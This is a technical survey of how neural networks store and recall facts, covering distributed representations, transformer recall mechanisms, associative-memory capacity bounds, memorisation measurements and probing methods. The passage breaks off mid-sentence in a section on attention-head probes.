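# Reading, Locating and Editing Facts in Distributed Neural Representations

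## What it means for a network to store a fact

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large collection of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the program's outputs match a set of examples. Language models, the networks behind chatbots, are trained in this way to predict text, and they learn many facts in the process. A model asked for Angela Merkel's mother tongue will probably answer German, although no programmer typed that fact in and no labelled entry in the model's files contains it. Researchers have studied how networks can store facts since the 1980s. More recently, they have tried to read single facts out of trained networks, find where in the weights a fact is stored, change one fact without disturbing the rest, and check how a network arrived at a given answer.

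### Rows and patterns

A database stores a fact as a record, often as a fact triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Angela Merkel, native language, German). Each record has an address, which a program can use to read, overwrite or delete the record without changing neighbouring records.

A network could represent each item with its own unit. Units are the basic elements of a network, and each has one activity level at a time. *Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) calls this a local representation and contrasts it with a distributed representation, in which each item is a pattern of activity over many units and each unit takes part in many items. A distributed memory stores an item by adjusting the connections between units so that part of the pattern brings back the rest. While a pattern is inactive, it does not exist anywhere. The network can re-create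 it because the connection strengths have changed, but each connection serves many patterns, so nobody can point to where a particular item is stored.

Hinton and colleagues regard sharing weights among facts as useful. If a network learns that chimpanzees like onions, and its pattern for gorillas resembles its pattern for chimpanzees, the same weight changes strengthen its prediction that gorillas like onions. A database would need a separate rule to make that inference. When the items are unrelated, the same effect is unwanted and is called interference. Sharing also makes it harder to tell remembering from making things up. A pattern may be stable because the network stored it or because storing several other patterns happened to make it stable, and the output may not show which.

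### The family-tree network

*Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts* (Hinton, 1986) gives a small worked example, which also appears in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986). It uses two invented family trees of identical shape, one with twelve English people and one with twelve Italians. Together the trees contain 104 facts of the form (person, relationship, person), using twelve relationship words such as father, aunt and nephew.

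The network had 24 input units for the first person and 12 for the relationship, with exactly one unit switched on in each group. Each group fed its own layer of six units. Both of these layers fed a central layer of 12, which fed a layer of six and then 24 output units, one per person. The input code was deliberately uninformative, so nothing about Colin's unit marked him as English or young. Hinton trained the network on 100 of the 104 facts by back-propagation, a procedure that calculates how much each weight contributes to the error at the output and adjusts the weight to reduce that error. After 1,500 passes through the examples, the network got all 100 right. Given Colin and "has-aunt", it turned on the output units for both of his aunts and no others.

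Of the six units that received the first person, one learned to separate the English from the Italians. Another tracked generation, with an intermediate activity level for the middle generation, and a third tracked the branch of the family. No training example mentioned these properties, but they emerged because they make the regularities of the two trees easy to express. None of the six units encoded the person's sex. Hinton's explanation is that each relationship word already determines the sex of the answer, so the first person's sex was of no use.

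The network therefore represents Colin as a combination of activity levels on units that also represent the other 23 people. No unit stands for the fact about his aunts. Deleting that fact would require changing weights that also help the network name his sister's aunts and those of Alfonso, who occupies Colin's position in the Italian tree.

Hinton then tested the network on the four facts he had held back. It got all four right in one training run and three in a second run that started from different random weights. The test is tiny, but it shows why "store" is an odd word for what the network does. Rumelhart and colleagues count a network as knowing a triple if it produces the third term when given the first two, and by that standard the network knew facts it had not been trained on.

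### The parts of a transformer

Most present-day language models are transformers. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. A lookup table turns each input token into an embedding, a vector of numbers. The model then keeps one running vector for each token position, and every layer adds something to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running vector the residual stream. It carries each layer's results to later layers but does no processing itself. Gaperon, the model examined in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), has 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers at each position.

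A layer has two parts. Attention moves information between positions: several attention heads work side by side, and each one computes how much every available position matters to the current one and brings over a weighted mixture of what is there. The MLP layer (short for multi-layer perceptron) then transforms each position on its own. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, write the two steps as follows, leaving out some normalisation:

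$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell}, \qquad m_i^{\ell} = W_F^{\ell}\,\sigma\!\left(W_I^{\ell}\,(a_i^{\ell} + x_i^{\ell-1})\right)$$

Here $x_i^{\ell}$ is the residual stream at position $i$ after layer $\ell$, $a$ is what attention adds and $m$ is what the MLP layer adds. $W_I$ and $W_F$ are weight matrices, and $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function applied between them. After the last layer, another matrix, the unembedding, turns the vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities. The prediction for the next token depends on the vector at the last position, which is the only position with access to the whole prompt because attention uses only the current and earlier positions.

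### From "Angela Merkel" to "German"

The prompt "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is" follows a stock template, which *Persuasion Tokens for Editing Factual Knowledge in LLMs* (2026) uses with dozens of other names. The tokenizer may well split the surname in two, for example into "Mer" and "kel". At first, the vector at "kel" reflects little more than that fragment.

Geva and colleagues describe recall as then taking three steps. At "kel", the last token of the subject, attention brings in the earlier parts of the name, and the early MLP layers add properties that training has associated with the person, which for Merkel might include Germany, politics and physics. Meanwhile, information about the relation, mother tongue, moves to the last position, "is". In later layers, attention heads at "is" extract the matching property from the vector at "kel". The vector at "is" now points towards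 "German", so the unembedding and softmax give that token a high probability.

Geva and colleagues developed this account by studying GPT-2 and GPT-J, two early open models, using only prompts that the models completed correctly. They saw the final extraction step in about 70 per cent of the predictions. The Merkel example illustrates their account. The account does not fully settle where the fact is stored, because the attention heads that perform the extraction often hold pairings of subjects and properties in their own weights.

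Beckmann (2026), in *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features*, describes an idealised case in which an MLP layer stores a fact. Attention combines "Michael" with "Jordan", the first MLP matrix responds to the pair, and the second adds "plays basketball" to the residual stream. In the simplest version, a single weight would hold the fact. Beckmann does not expect this in real models, because their features are thought to overlap in shared units (superposition), though researchers still dispute whether they do. With such overlap, many weights would together store the fact as an association between two directions in activation space.

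### Weights and activations

The model's answer "German" depends on both its weights and its activations. Training left something in the weights that makes the answer possible, and those weights are the same when the model is writing a cake recipe. The activations are the vectors the model computes at each point while processing an input, and they exist only for that input. Beckmann compares this difference to the philosophical distinction between dispositional and occurrent belief. People still believe that Paris is in France while they are asleep, but they are not thinking it.

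Much confusion in this field comes from conflating facts stored in weights with facts represented in activations. Finding "German" in the vector at "kel" shows that the model has computed it on this prompt, but not which weights were responsible, or even that the weights supplied the fact. If the prompt had opened by saying that Merkel grew up speaking German, attention could have copied the word from there. Answering from the weights alone, without help from a document or database, is called parametric recall. Overwriting an activation affects only one run, whereas changing a weight affects every later prompt that uses it, including prompts about other people.

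### Right answers for the wrong reasons

In *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019) proposed treating a language model as a database. They turned triples into sentences with a gap, such as "Dante was born in ___", and counted a fact as known if the model filled the gap correctly, which is essentially the 1986 criterion. The best model, Google's BERT-large, ranked the right word first 32.3 per cent of the time, averaged over 41 relations from Wikidata. A conventional system that extracted triples from text, with generous help in matching names, scored 33.8 per cent.

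A baseline that gave the most common answer for each relation, regardless of the subject, scored 22.0, about two thirds of BERT's result. Petroni and colleagues cautioned that BERT had not necessarily succeeded "for the right reasons".

Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze (2019) showed in *E-BERT* that BERT can get a fact right for the wrong reason, by guessing from a person's name. BERT correctly gave French as the native language of the actor Jean Marais, but it gave Italian for Daniel Ceccaldi, a French actor with an Italian-sounding name, and Spanish for Sylvia Lopez. They then removed questions whose answer appeared in the subject's name, and questions where BERT already linked the person's first name or surname with the right answer. The name filter alone removed 58 per cent of the native-language questions. With both filters applied, the smaller BERT model's overall score fell from 29.2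 to 20.2 per cent.

The Merkel prompt has the same weakness. A model with no information about her could produce "German" from her surname alone. Newer models make fewer of BERT's mistakes, but a single correct answer still doesn't show whether the model stored the fact or guessed from the name, because both would produce the same word.

This problem also affects studies of mechanism. In *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024) examined a standard set of 1,209 prompts that GPT-2 XL completes correctly. They judged that 510 of the completions probably rested on shortcuts such as the sound of a name, and that 365 concerned facts too obscure for the model to have memorised. Geva and colleagues used the same set for their GPT-2 evidence. The three steps they describe may still be right for real recall, but the averages behind them probably mix recall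 with educated guessing. Saynova and colleagues found that the two look different inside the model.

Outright errors are hard to spot from a model's output. GPTKB, a collection of triples generated by a language model, correctly gives Angela Merkel's birthplace and political party, but it also lists Prime Minister of the United Kingdom among the positions she has held, in the same format as the true entries.

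### Four questions

Accessing a fact in a network can mean four different things, and succeeding at one does not guarantee success at the others.

*Can the fact be read out?* A researcher tries to recover the fact from the activations or weights instead of relying on the model's next word. A good method returns the right object for facts that were not used to build it. It also reproduces the model's errors, so if the model has Merkel's language wrong, the method should return that wrong language. A method that has itself learned which surnames are German can score well without revealing anything about the network. Failure to recover a fact is also weak evidence that the network doesn't store it. *Evaluating Contextually Mediated Factual Recall* (2026) tested nine models on 1,742 facts in five languages and found that recall was consistently worse when a sentence of context introduced the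 person indirectly, although the underlying fact was the same.

*Where is the fact held?* An answer names particular weights or components, and an experimenter can test it by disabling them. If the answer is right, the network should lose the fact about Merkel's mother tongue but keep those about her birthplace and other people's languages. A fact may have no compact location, as with Colin's aunts in the family-tree network. Carefully showing that a fact is spread over much of a model would also be a good result.

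*Can it be changed?* Suppose someone edits a model so that Merkel's mother tongue becomes French. The model should give the new answer however the question is worded, and related answers that follow from it, such as the language she spoke as a small child, should change too. Her husband's mother tongue should stay the same. This is difficult because, as the example of the chimpanzees and onions illustrates, a network that stores facts in shared weights spreads new information according to how similar its patterns are, which need not match what logically follows.

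A system's route to an answer is the chain of components and sources it uses to get there. The aim is to verify that the system used the route its designers intended, such as a stored fact rather than a guess from a name. Correct answers cannot settle this. Cases where the routes lead to different answers are more useful. For example, Daniel Ceccaldi's name suggests Italian, but the correct answer is French. A stronger test is to intervene on the system. If the designers are right about the route, disabling it should make the answer fail, and disabling the alternatives should leave the answer unchanged. If the system still gives the answer with the intended route disabled, the answer was available from somewhere else.

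## Mathematical models of facts stored in shared weights

A linear associative memory is a single matrix that stores many facts in the same weights, and it is simple enough to check by hand. Hinton's family-tree network also held its facts in shared weights, but tracing by hand how those weights produce the names of Colin's aunts would be impractical. Theorists use linear associative memories, and larger models built from them, to calculate how many facts a network of a given size can hold and how recall fails when the network holds too many.

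### One matrix, two facts

The memory stores pairs of vectors. In each pair, the key addresses a fact and the value is what the memory should return. For Angela Merkel's mother tongue, the key would stand for the combination of Merkel and mother tongue, and the value for "German". Multiplying a value, written as a column, by a key, written as a row, gives a matrix known as their outer product. The memory $W$ is the sum of these matrices over all $n$ facts:

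$$W = \sum_{i=1}^{n} v_i k_i^{\top}$$

Barnfield, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory*, credit this rule to work that Teuvo Kohonen published in 1972. Looking up fact $j$ means multiplying $W$ by its key:

$$W k_j = (k_j \cdot k_j)\, v_j + \sum_{i \neq j} (k_i \cdot k_j)\, v_i$$

If every key has length one, the first term is exactly the right value. The second term, crosstalk, contains every other stored value, weighted by how much its key overlaps with the key presented. The last step is to compare the result with a fixed list of values and pick the one with the highest dot product, much as a language model's unembedding scores every token in the vocabulary.

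Suppose the memory holds two facts, that Merkel's mother tongue is German and that Daniel Ceccaldi's is French. Let the keys be $k_1 = (1, 0)$ for Merkel and $k_2 = (0.6, 0.8)$ for Ceccaldi, and let the values $v_1$ (German) and $v_2$ (French) have length one and stand at right angles. The keys overlap by 0.6, so

$$W k_1 = v_1 + 0.6\,v_2, \qquad W k_2 = 0.6\,v_1 + v_2.$$

For Merkel, German scores 1 and French scores 0.6, and for Ceccaldi the scores are reversed. Both lookups give the right answer by a margin of 0.4, despite considerable crosstalk.

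Choosing coordinates for the values shows what the weights look like. With $v_1 = (0.8, 0.6)$ and $v_2 = (-0.6, 0.8)$,

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 0.44 & -0.48 \\ 1.08 & 0.64 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The top-left weight, 0.44, is 0.8 from the German fact minus 0.36 from the French one, but this split can't be recovered from the weight alone. The right-hand column comes entirely from the French fact only because Merkel's key has a zero in second place. Rotating both keys by the same small angle would mix the two facts in all four weights without changing the keys' overlap or the result of either lookup.

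Someone who knows the key and value can still remove the French fact by subtracting $v_2 k_2^{\top}$. This changes all four weights, but the lookup for Merkel improves to exactly $v_1$. Methods that rewrite single facts in language models use the same kind of rank-one update.

Crosstalk from several stored facts can add up to a wrong answer. Suppose the memory also stores a second French speaker, with the key $(0.6, -0.8)$. That key also overlaps with Merkel's by 0.6, so the lookup for Merkel now returns $v_1 + 1.2\,v_2$, and the memory outputs French. The error occurs because similar keys return similar values, even when the correct values differ. The same property let Hinton and colleagues' example network carry a fact about chimpanzees over to gorillas.

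### How many facts fit

Keys at right angles to each other produce no crosstalk, but a $d$-dimensional space can hold only $d$ of them. If the keys are allowed to overlap slightly, it can hold vastly more.

Barnfield and colleagues calculated the limit for random keys and values. The right answer then scores close to 1, while each wrong answer's score scatters around zero with a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{n}/d$. A lookup has to beat all the wrong answers at once, and the highest of $n$ such scores is typically $\sqrt{2 \log n}$ standard deviations above zero. Setting that highest score equal to 1 gives

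$$d^2 = 2\,n \log n.$$

They proved that this is a sharp boundary as $n$ and $d$ grow. Some matrix almost certainly retrieves every fact if $d^2$ is larger by any fixed proportion, and almost certainly none does if $d^2$ is smaller by a fixed proportion. The plain sum of outer products needs a larger matrix, with $d^2 > 8\,n\log n$, because a few facts end up with too small a margin. The proof sets aside a small block of coordinates to correct these facts.

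A square matrix as wide as Gaperon's residual stream has 4,096 rows and columns and about 16.8 million weights. If the keys had to be at right angles, it could store at most 4,096 facts. The formulas give limits of about 174,000 facts for the plain sum and about 630,000 for the best possible matrix, which is about one fact for every 27 weights. Both limits are for very large sizes, so they are only a guide at any particular size.

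Giorlandino, Goldt and Maillard (2026), in *Factual recall in linear associative memories*, found the same boundary using a simplified problem in which each key has a separate set of wrong answers. They also compared the plain sum with matrices trained by gradient descent. In the plain sum, the right answers score well on average, but their scores vary so much that some fall below a competitor. Near capacity, the best matrix instead places the right answers' scores just above the highest competitor, with little variation, so a nearly full memory can recall every fact correctly but only by small margins.

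A capacity of $d^2$ is possible because the model only has to pick the answer from a list. A Hopfield network, an associative memory from 1982, instead has to settle into each stored pattern and stay there, and Giorlandino and colleagues put its capacity at about $0.14d$ patterns.

### What an MLP adds

The nonlinear function between an MLP layer's two weight matrices can suppress crosstalk. *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* (Nichani, Lee and Bietti, 2024) describes a construction in which the first matrix is random and the second stores the facts as a sum. If the hidden layer is wide enough, the nonlinear function in effect raises every overlap between keys to a power. Cubing reduces the overlap in the two-fact example from 0.6 to 0.216 but leaves the right answer's score at 1, so the lookup for Merkel returns roughly $v_1 + 0.216\,v_2$.

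An MLP built on this principle with a hidden layer of width $m$ can store a number of facts proportional to $md$, apart from logarithmic factors. The product $md$ is roughly its number of weights. Nichani and colleagues trained small memories and searched for the largest set of facts each could recall with 99 per cent accuracy. The size of this set scaled with $d^2$ for the single matrix and with $md$ for the MLP.

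The vectors inside language models tend to cluster, although it is convenient to assume they are random. In *MLPs are Hebbians*, Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026) give a formula that sets an MLP's weights without training and also works for clustered vectors. Clustering reduces capacity because nearby keys activate each other's facts and nearby values are harder to tell apart. For evenly spread vectors, the MLP stores $F$ facts with a number of weights proportional to $F \log F$, the best rate that information theory allows. Storing each fact in its own hidden unit, as trained models do according to some accounts, would use weights less efficiently.

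Garcia and colleagues also found that a transformer can fail to use a fact that its MLP stores. They put a trained fact-storing MLP into a transformer whose attention had to find the key among irrelevant tokens. The MLP alone decoded every fact once all the margins were above zero, but the transformer kept making mistakes until the margins were well above zero. Attention gives the MLP a slightly inexact key, which causes errors on facts with small margins.

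### A transformer that looks up facts

A language model has to assemble the key from a subject and a relation somewhere in the prompt. Nichani and colleagues modelled this with a small artificial task. Each sequence contains one subject token, one relation token and a number of meaningless ones, and the model must give the answer belonging to that subject and relation. Each token has a fixed random vector. Nichani and colleagues proved that a transformer with one layer can reach 100 per cent accuracy in two different ways.

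One way to store facts uses attention without an MLP. Attention picks out the subject and relation tokens and ignores the rest. Its output matrices then act as linear memories that turn each of those tokens into a blend of all the answers associated with it. "France" adds to the scores of Paris and the French president, and "capital" adds to the score of every capital city. Paris scores highest because only it gets a contribution from both, so no component has to store the triple (France, capital, Paris) as a unit. This works because no two relations in the task share an answer.

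In the other construction, attention adds the vectors for "France" and "capital". The sum is a key, for which the MLP returns the value "Paris". The MLP therefore stores the facts, and the number of weights it needs is proportional to the number of subject–relation pairs, up to logarithmic factors. The attention-only design needs a similar number of attention weights, provided that the vectors are wide enough for the blends. A trained model could use fewer weights of one kind and more of the other and keep its accuracy close to 100 per cent, but it always needed a minimum of attention to filter out the noise.

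Nichani and colleagues also analysed how a simplified version of this model learns. When there are many more subjects than relations, the model passes through a stage where its predictions depend only on the relation. At that stage, it gives the same probabilities for the capital of France as for the capital of any other country, spread over the capitals in its training data. If training stopped there, the model would resemble the baseline of Petroni and colleagues, which does not use the subject.

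These are proofs that suitable weights exist. In *Learning to Recall with Transformers Beyond Orthogonal Embeddings*, Vural, Bietti and colleagues (2026) study the separate problem of finding such weights by training. Their task leaves out relations. One token in a sequence of length $L$ carries a special mark, and the model must find that token and give the label paired with it. The token vectors are again random, so they overlap. Vural and colleagues followed the model through three steps of gradient descent. The first and third steps update the matrix that stores the pairs, and the second updates attention.

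Storing $n$ pairs requires about $d^2 \ge n$ without an MLP and $md \ge n$ with one, ignoring logarithms. The MLP's first matrix stays random during training. It expands the vectors so that a wide hidden layer (large $m$) can make up for a small $d$, but its randomness also adds noise to training. Controlling this noise requires the number of training sequences times $d\sqrt{m}$ to exceed roughly $nL^2$, so doubling the sequence length $L$ quadruples the required product. When sequences are short, training can reach the best possible capacity with little more data than it takes to see every token once, but long sequences require either a larger model than storage alone needs or more examples. Vural and colleagues prove that part of this extra requirement is unavoidable for any method that learns only from the gradients of the untrained model.

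### Storing facts in the embeddings

When embeddings are fixed random vectors, the weight matrices must store all the facts. Real models also train their embeddings, which can hold facts too. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (Ravfogel, Yehudai et al., 2026) studies a one-layer transformer with trainable embeddings. The task has $N$ subjects and $R$ relations, and each relation pairs the subjects at random with answers from one shared list. An answer can therefore belong to several relations, so the model can no longer rely on finding the only answer that the subject and relation have in common.

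In this construction, each subject's embedding already contains all its attributes. If Merkel were a single token, her embedding would combine a vector for German, one for Hamburg and one for each of her other attributes. The relation token determines which part the MLP lets through. The MLP makes this selection the same way for every subject and stores no facts about any of them.

The dimension this requires is proportional to $R \log N$, so squaring the number of subjects only doubles it. The MLP's width grows at the same rate. But the embedding table has a row for every subject, and its total size still grows with the number of facts. The model has about as many parameters in total as one with a large MLP.

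Training produced solutions with these properties. With 4,096 subjects and 16 relations, a model with trainable embeddings recalled every fact at a dimension of 128, whereas one with frozen random embeddings needed at least 512. A linear map for each relation could read the answers out of the trained subject embeddings almost perfectly, but such maps did no better than chance on the frozen ones.

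Questions that chain several facts are harder. To answer "Who is the mother of the wife of x?" in one pass, the model needs either an MLP wide enough to act as a lookup table for all $NR$ facts, or embeddings that already contain the answer to every possible chain. For chains of $k$ relations, those embeddings need a dimension of about $R^k \log N$. If the model first writes down the wife's name, it can then look up her embedding, so each step is a single-fact question.

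### Bits per parameter

Theorems about random vectors usually don't specify constants that could matter a lot in practice. Two research groups have measured how much information trained transformers hold per weight, using made-up data whose information content they could calculate.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented biographies of up to 20 million people. Each person had a random birth date, birth city, university, subject of study and employer, among other details, which together came to 47.6 bits per person, not counting the name. After training models on the biographies, they used the models' errors on those details to calculate the minimum information the weights must contain. The best models held about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and none held more than 2.3. At that rate, a model with 100 million parameters could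 hold the details of nearly four million people. When each fact appeared 100 times, the best models held about 1 bit per parameter.

Compressing each weight to 8 bits after training had a negligible effect on capacity, but compressing to 4 bits reduced it to 0.7 bits per parameter. Irrelevant text reduced capacity more. When it made up seven eighths of the training text, the capacity for useful facts that appeared 100 times fell by a factor of 20. Adding a marker to the useful text, like a website name at the top of each page, reduced the loss to a factor of 2.

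Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained models on random sequences instead of language. Each sequence had 64 tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it contained exactly 704 bits and had no pattern to learn. They measured memorisation as the number of bits saved by using the model to encode the data. As the dataset grew, this amount levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Storing each weight with 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83, so most of the extra precision was not used for memorisation.

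The two results are compatible, since one group counted facts within English sentences and the other counted arbitrary strings. Both are averages over the whole model. Specifying one of 200 birth cities takes 7.6 bits, or about four parameters at Allen-Zhu and Li's rate, but this doesn't mean that four specific parameters store the city. The averages are still useful for comparing models. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), for example, uses the link between factual knowledge and model size to estimate how many parameters a closed model has.

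A newer measurement appears to contradict this steady rate. Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, looked for the smallest one-layer transformer that could perfectly memorise sets of 45 to 49,920 random triples. The dimension it needed grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts. They showed the models each fact up to 40,000 times, and they attribute the less favourable results of earlier studies to short training and poorly tuned settings.

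Better training may well explain part of the gap, but the embedding table matters at least as much. Basareh and colleagues count it separately, and in their experiments it gains rows as the number of facts grows. Random triples cannot be compressed, so the information must be stored somewhere, and a table with that many rows has room for it. A language model has a fixed vocabulary and cannot add a row for every new person it reads about, so the logarithmic rule would be the wrong way to predict how many facts it can hold.

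### Which construction a trained model uses

These models show that a network can, in principle, recall every fact in a large set exactly without giving any fact its own location. They also show that facts can be stored in at least three places: attention, the MLP layers and the embeddings. Knowing that a network answers correctly, or how many facts it holds, isn't enough to tell which of these it uses.

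Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments show that measuring a model's capacity is not enough to determine which layers store its facts. They removed every MLP layer from GPT-2's design before training and still measured about 2 bits per parameter, as long as training presented each fact 1,000 times. With 100 presentations, capacity fell by a factor of more than 1.5. Attention layers can evidently store facts when there are no MLP layers, but a model that has MLP layers may well store facts in them, especially facts that appear less often in training.

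Showing that a trained layer can be described as an associative memory is also not enough to identify what training stored in it. Garcia and colleagues prove that, after a suitable rescaling, any MLP exactly equals a sum over stored examples like the one at the start of this section's mathematics, with a more elaborate measure of overlap. The examples can be any sufficiently varied inputs, paired with the MLP's outputs for them, including inputs the network never saw in training.

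Interventions can separate the possibilities, at least in small models. Ravfogel and colleagues trained their transformer, froze it and invented a new set of random facts. They then wrote the new answers into the subject embeddings and changed nothing else. The frozen MLP picked out many of the new answers correctly, which a lookup table for the old facts could not have done.

When Ravfogel and colleagues made the dimension too small for 16 relations, 78 to 84 per cent of the errors were answers to a different question about the same subject, such as a birthplace in place of a mother tongue, compared with 0.37 per cent expected by chance. In models with frozen embeddings and similar accuracy, 39 per cent of errors were of this kind, compared with 84 per cent.

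The evidence from full-sized language models is weaker. In five such models, Ravfogel and colleagues used linear maps to read many attributes from the vector at the last token of a subject's name. The maps worked best around 50 to 80 per cent of the way through the layers. This fits the geometric account, but it is a correlation, and they did not repeat the embedding swap in these models. The swap would be hard to do for Merkel if her name spans several tokens, because she would have no embedding row of her own. Earlier layers would have to assemble the vector containing her attributes, and their weights would have to supply the facts.

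## Reading facts with trained probes and relation maps

The linear maps that Ravfogel and colleagues used to read attributes out of full-sized models are probes. A probe is a small model that researchers train to predict a property, such as a person's mother tongue, from another network's activations. Training a probe takes little compute and leaves the network unchanged. But the probe itself learns during training, so a correct prediction may come from the activations or from what the probe learned.

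### How a linear probe works

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model's activations represent people's mother tongues. The researcher runs the model on sentences that name many different people without mentioning their languages, and saves the residual stream vector $h$ at the last token of each name, after some chosen layer. Each saved vector gets a label, such as German for Merkel. The probe then turns a vector into a probability for each language:

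$$p = \mathrm{softmax}(Wh + b)$$

$W$ has one row per language. A language's score is the dot product of its row with $h$, plus its entry in $b$. Training adjusts $W$ and $b$ to make the labelled languages more probable. The last step is to test the probe on people outside its training set.

Testing on new people is essential because a linear probe can fit almost any set of labels when each vector has more numbers than there are training examples. If each vector has 4,096 numbers and the training set has 2,000 people, the probe can nearly always match every label exactly, even if someone assigned the languages at random.

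The probe can still guess from surnames, because the vector at "kel" also carries information about how the name is spelled. The choice of labels matters too. If they come from Wikidata, the probe is marked right for predicting the correct language even when the model itself would name the wrong one.

### Control tasks

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced a way to measure how much a probe can learn by itself. They probed ELMo, a language model from 2018, for each word's part of speech. They built a control task by assigning a random part of speech to every word in the vocabulary. If "dog" was assigned "adverb", it counted as an adverb wherever it appeared. ELMo cannot have learned these random tags, so a probe can get them right only by recognising the word and memorising its tag. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task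 minus its accuracy on the control task.

A linear probe scored 97.2 per cent on the real tags and 71.2 per cent on the random ones, giving a selectivity (the difference between the two scores) of 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3 and 92.8, a selectivity of 4.5. The larger probe could have memorised most of its answers, even though its accuracy on the real tags was almost the same as the linear probe's. Shrinking its hidden layer to 10 units barely lowered that accuracy and raised selectivity to 16.6. Measuring selectivity can also change which part of a network looks more informative. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second, but lower selectivity.

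This control needs to be adapted for facts. If each person gets a random language, no probe can predict the languages of people it has never seen, so the control score will be low whatever the probe is doing. Assigning a random language to each surname would be more informative, because a probe that did well on that control could also be getting many of its real answers from surnames.

Researchers still use control tasks, and they choose each one to test for a shortcut they suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict whether transplanting an activation from a written chain of reasoning would succeed. Transplants from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting an activation's position. The control therefore shuffled the labels among activations from the same position. The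 real probes outscored their controls by an average of 0.28 in a Llama model and 0.26 in a Qwen model, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Low selectivity is harder to interpret. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), it means that researchers can't tell whether the probe exploited spurious features, but it doesn't show that the property is absent. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that a prompt-based probe scored 74.48 per cent on random tags, although a separate test had suggested that this probe learned little by itself. The paper attributes this conflict to the assumption that only the probe can be responsible for success on random labels. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) avoids the comparison with random labels by measuring how many bits it takes to communicate the real labels to someone who already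 has the activations. If the probe has to memorise the labels one by one, the message is long even when the final accuracy is high.

### One linear map per relation

A probe for mother tongue can only choose from the languages in its training labels. *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* (Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2023) derives a map from the model's own computation instead of training one on labelled answers, and this map can return any token in the vocabulary.

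In the prompt about Merkel's mother tongue, let $s$ be the vector at "kel" after a middle layer and $o$ the vector at "is" after the last layer, from which the model predicts "German". Everything the model does in between is a complicated function, $o = F(s)$. Near any one example $s_i$, a straight-line approximation describes it:

$$F(s) \approx F(s_i) + J_i\,(s - s_i)$$

The matrix $J_i$, called the Jacobian, records how much each number in $o$ changes when each number in $s$ changes slightly. Hernandez and colleagues computed it for eight examples of a relation and averaged the results:

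$$o \approx Ws + b, \qquad W = \frac{1}{8}\sum_{i=1}^{8} J_i, \qquad b = \frac{1}{8}\sum_{i=1}^{8}\bigl(F(s_i) - J_i s_i\bigr)$$

In practice they also multiplied $W$ by a constant greater than one, because the averaged map underestimates how much $o$ changes. To decode a new subject, they applied the map to its vector and then applied the unembedding. They measured a map's faithfulness by how often its top word matched the model's own prediction.

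They tested 47 relations, covering more than 10,000 facts, mainly in GPT-J. The relations included facts about named people and places, general knowledge such as the colour of a banana, and linguistic relations. For 48 per cent of the relations, the map matched the model for more than half of the subjects. It did better than a linear regression fitted to the same number of examples. It did much worse when applied to the subject's initial embedding, which fits Geva and colleagues' account of early layers adding properties to the subject's vector.

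The failures were mostly relations whose answers are names of people or companies. GPT-J correctly named the chief executives of 69 companies, but no linear method matched it on more than 6 per cent of them. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that such relations have too many possible answers for the model to encode them linearly at a single layer.

Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, found the same spread in a newer model, OLMo-3-7B. The map for a country's capital agreed with the model 87.5 per cent of the time, and the map for a person's father 7.5 per cent. They propose that the spread depends on how strongly the subject alone evokes the answer. To test this, they built maps from the prompt "X is known for", which names no relation, and checked how highly these maps ranked the model's answer to each specific question.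 Across 28 relations, this score had a rank correlation of 0.74 with the faithfulness of the relation's own map. In six other models, the correlation ranged from 0.43 to 0.69.

They also tested the two terms of the maps separately. For 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city, the map for capitals gave the correct capital for 12. It was still correct for 12 when they replaced its subject term, $Ws$, with the one from the map for largest cities. The constant $b$ alone gave no correct capitals. On this evidence, $Ws$ supplies information about the country and $b$ specifies which kind of answer to give. The sum works much like the attention-only memory of Nichani and colleagues. The evidence is suggestive at best, because they tested so few countries and only one other pair of relations.

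Both research groups also scored only the first token of an answer, which makes some of the measured success look more impressive than it is. Asked where people studied, OLMo began its answer with "University" for 54 of 91 people, so a map that always returned "University" would be scored as correct for all 54. Similar names can also cause errors. The neutral-prompt map for the actor Barry Sobel returned "Jewish", "Israel" and "Holocaust", which suggests that the model confused him with the rabbi Henry Sobel.

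### What attention heads reveal about the relation

Popovič and Färber (2026), in *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, studied the end of recall, at the position where the model is about to produce the object. They asked which relation, such as "mother" or "constellation", a probe could recognise there, and which activations made it easiest to recognise.

They gave four models from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, sentences with the names blanked out. The models rewrote each sentence with the names filled in, and the probe used activations from just before the second name. Popovič and Färber separated out the vector that each attention head $h$ adds to the residual stream at that position, $t$:

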